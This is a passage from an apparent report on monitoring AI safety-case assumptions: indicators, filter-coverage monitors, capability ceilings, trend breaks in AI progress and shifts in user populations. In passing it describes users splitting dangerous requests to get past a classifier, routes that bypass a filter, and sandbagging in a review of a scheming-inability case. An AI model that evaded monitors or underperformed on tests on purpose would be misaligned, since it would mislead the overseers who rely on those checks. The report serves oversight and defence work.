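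### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 (UL, 2023), a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, requires developers to attach safety performance indicators to their safety cases. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a metric, real measurements of it, a threshold, and a claim in the safety case that is false if the metric crosses the threshold.

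Many useful measurements don't meet this definition. Passengers like a smooth ride through corners, but the safety case may contain no claim that depends on it. A 1% rate of missed detections on one camera isn't an indicator until someone works out how many misses the car's other sensors can make up for. Likewise, the biology assistant's daily count of flagged conversations isn't an indicator until the safety argument states a limit, such as 15 a day.

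Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators measure things that tend to come before harm, such as near misses and traffic violations. For the biology assistant, a lagging indicator would be the number of attacks that investigators trace back to it. Ratiu and colleagues note in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone.

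Leading indicators can also reveal faults that a backup hides. *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics* (Koopman, 2020) describes a car with two redundant computers, one of which fails every ten minutes. The passengers notice nothing because the other computer keeps working. But if the safety calculation assumed one failure a year, both computers will fail together much sooner than predicted. The biology assistant has a similar backup if the model itself refuses most of the dangerous requests that the filter misses. The company should count those refusals because the filter failed each time, even though the user got no answer.

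An improvement in a leading indicator doesn't always mean that serious harm has become less frequent. In American electric utilities, recorded injuries fell by about half over a decade while the rate of deaths stayed roughly the same. UL 4600 recommends checking what the leading indicators predicted against the accidents that followed. A company trying to prevent biological attacks has few or no attacks to check against, so it has to justify the link between indicator and harm in some other way.

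### Specifying a monitor

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, lists what developers should write down for each monitor: the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to decide. The table below gives these details for two of the biology assistant's assumptions, with invented numbers.

| | Filter coverage | Attempted misuse |
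|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The filter reads every request | An average of at most 15 in 10,000 conversations a day deserve a flag |
| Signal | Share of billed requests that have a filter result, for each route | Flagged conversations in the daily sample |
| Update rate | Every five minutes | Daily |
| Threshold | Below 99.9% in two successive readings | Alarm from a detector that tests the limit of 15 |
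| Response and deadline | Close the route within 30 minutes | Read the flagged conversations within two working days |
| Who decides | The engineer on call can close a route, and only the release board can exempt one | The head of misuse investigations, though only the release board can raise the limit |

The filter monitor uses billing records because a route that bypasses the filter may also bypass the filter's log but is less likely to bypass billing.

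*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* points out that the response to a failed assumption must not depend on that assumption. For example, making a filter stricter has no effect on a route where the filter isn't running.

Developers often neglect to settle how they will respond to a detected problem and who will decide. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that software now does much of the detecting and notifying, while staff still do much of the configuring, investigating and responding. Thirty of the sources reported unclear responsibilities or missing skills. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a similar gap in one AI developer's policy. Under the policy, the developer may update its safety cases if monitoring after release makes this necessary, but the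 policy gave little detail on what would count as necessary.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, also proposes making a named person or role responsible for keeping the assumptions up to date. Otherwise, a product change could make a monitor irrelevant while its readings still look normal.

### What a quiet monitor shows

If an indicator is violated and the measurement is correct, its claim is false, but an unviolated indicator doesn't show that the claim is true. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) gives the general reason, which is that observing a program up to now can show that something bad has happened, but usually can't show that nothing bad ever will. A claim may also already be false without violating its indicator, because the indicator covers only some of the ways the claim can fail. For example, users might split a dangerous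 request into parts that the classifier labels harmless.

Koopman and Kane's example of a rare incident shows how much stronger the evidence against a safety claim can be than the evidence for it. Suppose a safety case allows one incident of a given type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident does not refute the claim. A fleet that exactly meets the limit has a 26% chance of two or more incidents in 100 million kilometres, but only a 0.4% chance of five or more, so five would be strong evidence against the claim. Zero incidents over the same distance would be much weaker evidence for it, because a fleet with three times the permitted rate would still have a 5% chance of having none. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit, the fleet would have to drive 300 million kilometres without an incident.

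If the biology assistant's CUSUM raises no alarm for two weeks, it is very unlikely that flagged conversations have doubled, because the CUSUM would normally catch a doubling within two or three days. The absence of an alarm is not evidence about misuse that the classifier cannot recognise. A lack of recorded harm is also ambiguous. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, it may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance.

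The company should therefore label each assumption "holds", "violated" or "unknown". *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, similarly uses true, false and a question mark. Its monitor reports "true" only if every possible course of events that fits the observations meets the requirement. Few assumptions about a deployment could pass that test, since most might fail later. For a safety argument, "holds" has to mean that the evidence supports the assumption up to the date of the latest data.

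An assumption's status should change to unknown when its data are missing or too old. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* adds ambiguous and unauthenticated data to this list. The age limit depends on how often the assumption fails. If it fails about once a year, the chance that it has failed since the last measurement is 2% after a week and 22% after three months. A company that accepts a 5% chance must change the status to unknown after 19 days. If it tests the assumption once a quarter, the status would then be unknown for most of the quarter.

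Sometimes the status should be unknown even though the monitor is running normally. Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, studied repairs to publicly available software for building language-model applications. Liao confirmed 18 cases, across 11 projects, in which the software kept working but evidence did not reach the safety monitor or the decision that depended on it. In one case, a detector correctly recognised forbidden text, but the software had not connected the detector's result to the step that blocks output, so the text went through. Liao confirmed each case by putting a known marker in the affected part of the data and running the software before and after the repair. Liao chose cases that were practical to reproduce, so the study doesn't show how common such failures are.

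The biology assistant's company can apply the same idea with planted tests, which are harmless requests known to trigger the filter. If the filter hasn't recently blocked a planted test on a given route, the company should treat the filter's status on that route as unknown, even if the log looks complete.

### Five tests of observability

Before building a monitor, the company can ask five questions about the signal:

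- How many observations does it provide per day?
- How closely does it track the assumption?
- How long does it take to learn the true outcome?
- What share of the deployment does it cover?
- Can someone manipulate it?

The number of observations and the closeness of tracking combine into one figure:

information per day = observations per day × average evidence per observation.

Suppose each observation is a yes or a no, with a probability of "yes" of p0 while the assumption holds and p1 after it fails. The average evidence per observation after the failure is then

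p1 × ln(p1 / p0) + (1 − p1) × ln((1 − p1) / (1 − p0)).

For a doubling of the flagged conversations, this comes to 0.000387 nats per conversation, or 3.87 nats a day as before.

A better signal can cut detection time from weeks to minutes. When the mobile route let a fifth of requests bypass the filter, the share of blocked requests fell from 2 to 1.6 in a thousand. At 10,000 requests a day, that fall provides 0.43 nats of evidence a day, so it takes about 19 days to collect the 8.2 nats needed to limit false alarms to one per ten years. The company could instead check whether each request has a filter result. If logging faults normally lose one result in a thousand, the share of missing results jumps from 0.1% to 20%, and each request provides 0.88 nats. Checking after every request requires a higher threshold, 17.4 nats, but the company reaches it after about 20 requests, or three minutes.

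More observations don't help if the signal does not respond to the change. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) simulated changes in a dataset of about 590,000 transactions, some of them fraudulent. The monitors did not know which recent transactions were fraudulent, just as a bank doesn't until customers complain. They detected every simulated change that altered the mix of transactions. They missed the change in which fraud followed a new pattern but the overall mix stayed the same, because the data available to them contained no information about it.

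Waiting for the true outcomes avoids this problem but takes time. The total delay is the lag before outcomes arrive, plus the time needed to collect enough evidence and respond. With a lag of one year, a stream that provides 3.87 nats a day would reveal a doubling after a year and about two days. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested the effect of lag on a mental-health classifier whose precision gradually declined. A detector that received the outcomes immediately raised an alarm soon after the decline began. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental health, it raised no alarm during the simulation. Monitoring the classifier's 22 inputs gave occasional alerts even before the decline, and these did not become more frequent as the problem grew.

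Where a signal has no coverage, the assumption's status is unknown. If the company has promised some customers not to store their conversations, it can't use the flagged conversations to draw conclusions about those customers. A signal can also cover everyone but hide a change in one group. Suppose misuse attempts double only among one reseller's customers, who make up 5% of the sample. The total rises from 10 flags a day to 10.5, which provides 0.012 nats a day, so reaching a threshold of 8.2 nats takes nearly two years. If that reseller has a separate monitor, its count rises from 0.5 flags a day to 1, which provides 0.19 nats a day. Even with the threshold raised by 3 nats to allow for 20 such monitors, detection takes only about two months.

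People can make a good signal useless by manipulating it. Solozobov notes that fraudsters deliberately make their transactions resemble legitimate ones. An underage user can easily type a false birth date, but a university's purchase order is harder to fake. The company should therefore estimate the signal's information per day assuming an opponent who knows how the monitor works. It should also prevent the team whose product would be suspended from editing the log.

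### Grading the assumptions

The table grades ten assumptions that a safety argument for an AI system might include by how well the company can observe them. An assumption is directly observable if the company can measure it almost completely and immediately. It is observable by proxy if ordinary use provides a related signal. Some assumptions are observable only by experiment, because the company has to create situations that seldom occur in ordinary use. The rest are not observable in time, because the evidence would probably arrive after the harm. The grades are judgements about a typical product that customers use through the developer's own servers.

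| Assumption | Possible signal | Main weakness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter runs on all traffic | Filter results compared with billing records | A route missing from both | Direct |
| The running model is the version that passed the tests | Digital fingerprint of the model's files | Copies hosted by other companies | Direct |
| The developer has added no new tools | Configuration log | Tools that customers connect themselves | Direct |
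| Few users are under 18 | Age estimates from payments and behaviour | Shared accounts, false ages | Proxy |
| Most customers are researchers | Checked affiliations | Resold accounts | Proxy |
| Few customers attempt misuse | Flagged conversations | Split or disguised requests | Proxy |
| Beating the filter costs more than $50,000 | Paid attempts by hired testers | Few tests, each expensive | Experiment |
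| The model has no hidden dangerous ability | New tests with better prompts and tools | Testers may miss the right method | Experiment |
| Attackers lack advanced skills | Police cases, intelligence reports | Successful attackers stay hidden | Not in time |
| Users of downloadable weights leave the safeguards on | Modified copies posted online | Private copies send nothing back | Not in time |

A company can improve or worsen an assumption's grade by changing the product. If it checked identity documents, its users' ages would be close to directly observable, though people could still share accounts. If it released the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone could download them and run the model on their own computers. The company could no longer check the filter, the version or the tools on those copies, so three directly observable assumptions would become unobservable.

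The experimental assumptions have a different problem, which is that the company must pay for every observation. If each attempt to beat the filter costs $200,000, the company can't run one every day. It can instead schedule attempts after major updates and put an expiry date on the approval in the meantime.

Bollig's lecture notes include simple invented systems that show why some assumptions get the lowest grade. In one, a fault always produces a visible difference within two steps. In another, the difference always appears eventually, but there is no limit on how long it takes. In a third, the observer sees the same thing with or without the fault, so no monitor can detect it. Similarly, a downloaded copy with its safeguards removed may be discovered years later or never.

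When nobody can observe a condition, *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* recommends finding outside justification, using a cautious bound or making a weaker claim. For example, the company could try to show that the assistant is safe against attackers with $500,000, rather than assuming that attackers have at most $50,000. The argument would then hold even if the $50,000 estimate were much too low, but it might require stronger safeguards.

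### Indicators that check the indicators

Ratiu and colleagues examined how a safety argument that relies on indicators could fail. They object that the world is too open and changeable for any set of indicators to catch every way a safety case can become invalid, and that a large case contains too many claims to give each one an indicator. Even a good leading indicator may not leave enough time to investigate and respond before someone is hurt.

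They respond by adding eight indicators that monitor the others. One is violated when a serious loss happens without a warning from any lower-level indicator. Another detects overload, meaning that an indicator is violated again before staff have finished analysing its earlier violations. Others detect violations whose cause nobody can find, and violations that continue after the company has responded.

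This reply only partly meets the objection about an open world. An indicator that reacts only after a loss is acceptable when the loss is a minor collision, but not when it is a biological attack. Ratiu and colleagues also propose an indicator that can work without a loss. It is violated when a high-level claim fails but none of the indicators below it has reacted. The biology assistant's company could apply this indicator to the results from its hired testers. If they obtain a dangerous protocol from the live product while every monitor shows that its assumption holds, at least one monitor is missing, faulty or badly specified.

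Koopman also suggests counting surprises, meaning situations the designers did not know they had to plan for. If testers still find one every hour, users will probably encounter them about as often. If testers find none in many thousands of hours, frequent surprises after release are unlikely. This works only if testers are really looking, and a low count is less reassuring about attackers, who search for situations that testers missed.

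There is little evidence on how well any of this works in practice. Ratiu and colleagues call their eight indicators an incomplete starting point and have yet to validate them. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate monitoring in live use. The overload indicator is probably the easiest to try, because it needs only the dates when alarms arrive and investigations close.

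## Can a capability ceiling be monitored?

Developers can monitor a capability ceiling, but only slowly and imprecisely. A capability ceiling is the assumption that a model cannot do some dangerous thing, or cannot do it beyond a stated level. A safety argument that relies on one is called an inability argument. Capability tests are expensive, so results arrive only a few times a year, and a test stops being informative once models score near its maximum. Developers usually compensate by setting an alarm threshold below the ceiling. The warning time this gives them depends on how fast models improve, and in 2026 several measurements suggested that the pace of improvement had changed many months earlier.

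### New abilities from the same model

The biology assistant's release board assumed that the assistant cannot guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. This could become false even if the model's weights stay the same, because a test measures a model together with the prompts, tools and computing time that the testers gave it. Users may be better than the testers at elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model.

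Sometimes a better prompt is enough to raise an assistant's capability, such as an instruction to check each step of a plan before moving on. Tools can raise it more. Suppose making a weapon takes ten steps and the assistant gives correct guidance on each one 80% of the time. If errors are independent, a user gets through all ten steps 11% of the time. If a literature search raises the assistant's accuracy on each step to 95%, the user succeeds 60% of the time.

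Using more computation per answer has a similar effect. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts, although this helps only a user who can recognise the right answer.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on chosen examples, changes the model's weights. But when a customer fine-tunes a private copy, the developer's own model still matches the version that passed the tests.

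Later training by the developer can also make a model much more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. But GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results.

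### Four kinds of evidence

| Signal | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated evaluations | Scores on set tasks, or trials with volunteers | Few results a year, and scores reach a maximum |
| Capability indices | Many benchmarks merged into one scale | General ability, which may differ from the dangerous one |
| Staff productivity | How much faster the developer's own staff work with AI | People judge their own speed badly |
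| Users' reports | What customers and researchers say they have achieved | Late, and attackers don't publish |

The evaluator METR (2026) combined several of these when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and METR ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Because all this evidence is about one model, it gives a change-point detector something closer to one observation than to 212.

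Staff productivity could in principle provide data every day, but it is hard to measure. In early 2025 METR found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In February METR (2026) described problems with a follow-up study. Cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50 had affected who took part, and METR could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by then, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much.

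Counting output has a different flaw. Kwa argues that a large rise in the amount of code need not mean an equal rise in research speed. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes instant, while everything else takes as long as before, the research goes at most twice as fast, however much code is produced.

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing a more direct figure, the share of its AI R&D work that Claude "leads." *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the figure alongside the company's proposed measures of AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how well staff oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. A company could calculate such a share every week, as long as it kept the meaning of "leads" fixed.

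Users' reports are most useful for monitoring abilities that people would boast about. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of automated research, it was somewhat reassured that nobody had publicly reported Claude Opus 4.6 automating a major field. A lack of public reports about weapons would be weak evidence, since a successful attacker has strong reasons to stay quiet.

### Alert thresholds and safety margins

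An alert threshold is a test result that triggers action before a model reaches the ceiling. The gap between them has to cover any progress that happens before the developer can test again and respond:

margin = growth rate × (time to next test + time to respond) + allowance for error.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the biology assistant's company measures ability on a scale with the same growth rate, tests every six months and needs one month to respond, it must set its alert threshold about 8 points below the ceiling, before any allowance for error. If growth doubles, a model could score just below the threshold and its successor could reach the ceiling three and a half months later, two and a half months before the next test.

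The allowance for error is also large. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is about 3 points either way, or nearly three months of progress. The interval does not include the possibility that users will elicit the ability better than the testers did, so the company needs a separate allowance for that.

An alert threshold relies on an assumption about how fast models improve, instead of one about what a model can do. This assumption is easier to check because every developer's releases provide evidence about it. But a steady average rate of improvement can hide sudden jumps, so the company should test whenever it adds a tool or adopts a new model, and use the six-month date only as a backstop.

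### The review of Google DeepMind's argument

A safety argument can depend heavily on a developer's unexamined assumption about how fast capabilities grow, as Google DeepMind's scheming argument does. The company argued that a model would need both top human-level stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm by scheming, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, when a model stays below an alert threshold, the model card's rule is to assume that no model Google DeepMind develops before the next regular tests will reach the critical level either.

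Barrett and his fellow reviewers found no adequate justification for how long the safety case would remain valid, and no account of what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performs poorly on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the relevant abilities in deployment. The situational-awareness tests were narrow, and it was unclear which tools and stored information the assessed system included. Google DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Running the same tests every week would therefore have tracked performance on those tasks more closely but added little evidence about the model's abilities in deployment.

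The reviewers' criticism doesn't show that the model had dangerous abilities. They also couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. But a developer can specify scope more clearly. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic applied the report's conclusions to future models only within a specified scope.

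For the biology assistant, a list of events that would invalidate the safety argument might have three items: volunteers complete more than an agreed number of steps in a trial, a tester finds a method that raises scores by more than the elicitation allowance, and the company connects the assistant to a laboratory supplier. If any of these happened, the company would reopen the argument without waiting for a scheduled test.

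### When a test saturates

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that further improvement barely changes the result. Suppose the company gives the assistant the same 100 questions every quarter and wants to detect an improvement that doubles its odds of answering each one correctly. The formula for yes-or-no observations gives the evidence from each test.

| Score before | Score after | Evidence per test |
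|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 5.7 nats |
| 90% | 95% | 1.5 nats |
| 98% | 99% | 0.3 nats |
| Every answerable question | No change | 0 nats |

If a model usually scores 98%, the company would need about 19 tests, or nearly five years, to collect as much evidence as one test provides at 50%. The last row is included because some questions in a test may be faulty. Once a model answers all the others correctly, a better model gets the same score, so the stream's information per day falls to zero and the detector raises no alarm whatever happens. The status of the ceiling should then be "unknown", even though the tests still run on schedule.

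The company can see saturation coming, because a score has to pass through the informative range before it reaches the maximum. It should have a harder test ready by then and run both tests for a while. It also has to run older models on the new test, or the switch may look like a change in the models' progress.

METR's time-horizon measure shows how large that effect can be. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although none of the models had changed.

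Harder tests are also becoming difficult to make. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

### Anthropic's assumption about automated research

Anthropic's risk reports provide a dated record of how a capability ceiling came into doubt. Anthropic had assumed that its models could not automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If they could, progress might become fast enough to upset the balance of power between countries or cause other dangers before anyone had prepared for them.

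In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged the risk "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate all of the company's research. It gave five pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified | About 21 of 45 solved | Tests software repairs rather than research |
| First internal research suite | At or near the maximum on most tasks | Saturated |
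| Second internal research suite | 0.613 | Could rule out the ability only below 0.6 |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months | Small sample of opinions |
| Pace of improvement | "Relatively steady" over about a year | Low confidence, by Anthropic's own account |

The score of 0.613 meant that the suite could no longer rule out that the model matched a junior researcher. It did not show that the model did, so the conclusion had to rest on the other evidence. The survey usefully allowed for elicitation by asking what the model could do with three months of better tools. But even if the 16 people had been a random sample, finding that none of them disagreed would be compatible with up to 17% of all technical staff disagreeing.

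The next warning came in April, with Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, a set of notes on that model's system card, records that Anthropic found gains above the previous trend and attributed them to human research. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not substitute for its researchers, but it was less confident than it had been about any earlier model.

In its May review, METR found the February report's conclusion inadequately supported. It objected to the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted that the risk was very low, but on other grounds, including its own tests of the model. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. Anthropic's evidence mostly concerned whether Claude could replace a researcher, so it might not have shown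 such a speedup. METR asked for more leading indicators.

By August, Anthropic's models were writing most of its code, and Benzinga (2026) reported that the company believed AI had made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company admitting that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The company was therefore less confident in its assessment than before.

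The public wording left out some of the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the August report in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, but the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. Using one leading indicator from that version, METR calculated that research was going 1.97 times as fast.

METR then spent eleven weeks at the company. On November 5, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main public figure. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's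 version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

These figures matter because Anthropic's policy, rewritten in July, set a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold requires the company to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then.

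On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it was not relying on observations of current ones.

A threshold that counts expected progress can trigger a warning before the change appears in the data, which no detector can do. That seems right for a danger that may leave little time to respond. But Anthropic cannot calculate a false-alarm rate for its own forecasts, and outsiders cannot easily check them. For observed progress, an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 contains the threshold of 2, so the data could show clearly that progress had accelerated without settling whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

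### Trend breaks as change points

If an alert threshold assumes a steady rate of progress, a change in that rate is a change point. Researchers estimated several such changes from past results.

| Measure | Estimated break | Growth afterwards | Time from break to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | April 2024 | 1.9 times as fast | At least 19 months |
| Anthropic's version of the index | October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast | 13 months |
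| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | Falling 7.1 times as fast | 9 months |

The first estimate comes from Epoch AI, which compared the top score's growth over two years with its growth over the previous two. The data include a model released in November 2025, so the break was at least 19 months old when Epoch published the estimate. Epoch's later estimate of 14 points a year divides the data at September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. The date of the break therefore depends partly on how the analyst divides the data.

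The choice of measure also matters. In another analysis, Epoch AI compared seven shapes for the trend on each of four measures, using a criterion that penalises needless complexity. A single straight line fitted best on one measure, built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. That benchmark allows models only five attempts and no external tools, so it may miss the abilities that recent training has improved most.

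Looking back in this way gives a better estimate of when a trend changed, but a detector could raise an alarm sooner. A straight line through the record scores from September 2024 to June 2026 rises 14 points a year, and the records typically lie about 1.2 points above or below it. If growth doubled, scores after three months would be 3.5 points, or about three standard deviations, above the old line. The next record would then set off an alarm with a fixed limit at that level. This calculation assumes the old line is known exactly and ignores revisions to past scores, so a real detector would need a wider limit.

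Such an alarm would probably have sounded in November 2026. The trend line gives a top score of about 168 for November 9, the day Claude Fable 5.2 was released. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11 reported that the model had scored 174, which put the frontier about five months ahead of the old trend. Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 in June, so Anthropic's best public score had risen 11.5 points in five months, more than the 8 points the margin allowed for in seven months.

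We cannot tell from one high score whether growth has sped up or has jumped once and will continue at its old rate. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted well. In that case, the lasting acceleration would be smaller than METR's estimate.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a different explanation: OpenAI and Anthropic may each have had a one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. The industry's acceleration in 2024 came mostly from OpenAI, and Anthropic's growth roughly doubled only in late 2025. If the gains were one-time, AI's help with research may explain less of Anthropic's acceleration than the about 80% that METR tentatively estimates, and there would be less reason to expect growth to keep accelerating.

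Combining companies' figures can create an acceleration that none of them experienced. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives a revenue example. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger share of the total, the combined growth rate rose towards tenfold without either company's own rate needing to change.

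OpenAI's pretraining loss avoids that problem because all the figures come from one company. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, measured on internal code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to the results. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. They published their analysis on November 24, about nine months after the break. OpenAI could have seen the change much earlier in its own records, so outside reviewers had to wait for OpenAI to publish the data as well as for enough evidence to accumulate.

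Thirteen models is a small sample for estimating two slopes and the date of a break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI had little held-out data and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the acceleration but suggests that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the steep fall is a period of catching up that might soon end.

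The loss and the index can each miss changes that the other shows. The loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a detector run on it would have missed the gains from reasoning models. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, explains that the loss missed these gains because it does not depend on reinforcement learning. In 2026 the reverse happened, when OpenAI's loss broke its trend but two capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models may differ in how well they use longer answers. A developer should therefore monitor both measures, with a higher threshold for each to offset the extra false alarms from running two monitors.

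Google DeepMind's figures gave little sign of a break. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. The steady rise may mean that the acceleration had reached only some developers, or that the companies' indices respond to different abilities. But in an interview that The News International published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

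A detector can show when the pace of progress changed but not why, and Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires knowing the cause. The cause matters much less for the biology assistant, because faster progress uses up the safety margin at the same rate whether it comes from AI systems doing research, more computing power or a backlog of human ideas. The company should therefore run its next test sooner whatever the cause.

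## Can a change in who uses the system be detected?

A developer that can sort its users into the right groups can often detect within days or weeks that the mix of users has changed. Sorting them is the hard part, because most people never prove their age, job or purpose, and many reach the model through an account or product that hides them from the developer. Monitoring all users together is a poor substitute, since a large change in a small group barely changes the total.

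### What approvals assume about users

A release board may make assumptions about users' age, expertise, vulnerability or purpose, or assume that the users are people. The biology assistant's board relied on expertise and purpose, since it expected mostly researchers doing research. A companion chatbot, which plays a friend, partner or fictional character, may be safe only for adults who are not in a mental-health crisis. Other safety arguments hold only if a person reads each answer before acting on it, which stops being true when a customer connects the model to a program that sends thousands of requests a day and acts on the replies.

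These assumptions can fail because new people start using the system or because existing users change how they use it. A cheap consumer plan may bring hobbyists to the biology assistant. An adult who started using a companion chatbot for entertainment may depend on it for company a year later.

### New users or new behaviour

To get the overall rate of flagged conversations, the company multiplies each group's share of conversations by that group's rate and adds up the results. A change in the overall rate therefore has two parts:

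change in overall rate = sum of (change in share × average rate) + sum of (average share × change in rate).

The averages are halfway between the old and new values. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates in countries whose populations differ in age.

Suppose the biology assistant's flagged conversations rise from 10 to 19 a day after the company launches a consumer plan.

| Group | Share before | Share after | Flag rate before | Flag rate after |
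|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 90% | 80% | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| Hobbyists | 10% | 20% | 0.55% | 0.55% |

The larger share of hobbyists adds 5.5 flags a day and the smaller share of researchers removes 0.75, so the new mix accounts for 4.75 of the nine extra flags. The other 4.25 come from researchers, who now trigger flags twice as often. Limiting the consumer plan would not reduce these, so the company would have to read the researchers' flagged conversations, which might reveal a new line of research or stolen accounts.

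A change in who uses the system and a change in how often their conversations are flagged can also cancel out. If the hobbyists' share had doubled while their flag rate fell to 0.3%, and researchers had behaved as before, the total would have stayed at 10 flags a day. A monitor on the total would have raised no alarm, even though a fifth of conversations would have come from people the board had not planned for.

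The result depends on how the company defines the groups. If the hobbyists became younger, the formula would count any effect of that as a change in behaviour, because it treats hobbyists as one group. Adaptive text monitors may suggest a group the company has overlooked, but Zhou and colleagues warn that a language model may pick out something only correlated with the real cause.

Following the same users over time is another way to separate the two parts. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of consumer use in about a year. They traced this mainly to changing habits among people who had joined at the same time, and much less to differences between new and old users, so a check at sign-up would have missed most of the change.

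### A small group inside a large total

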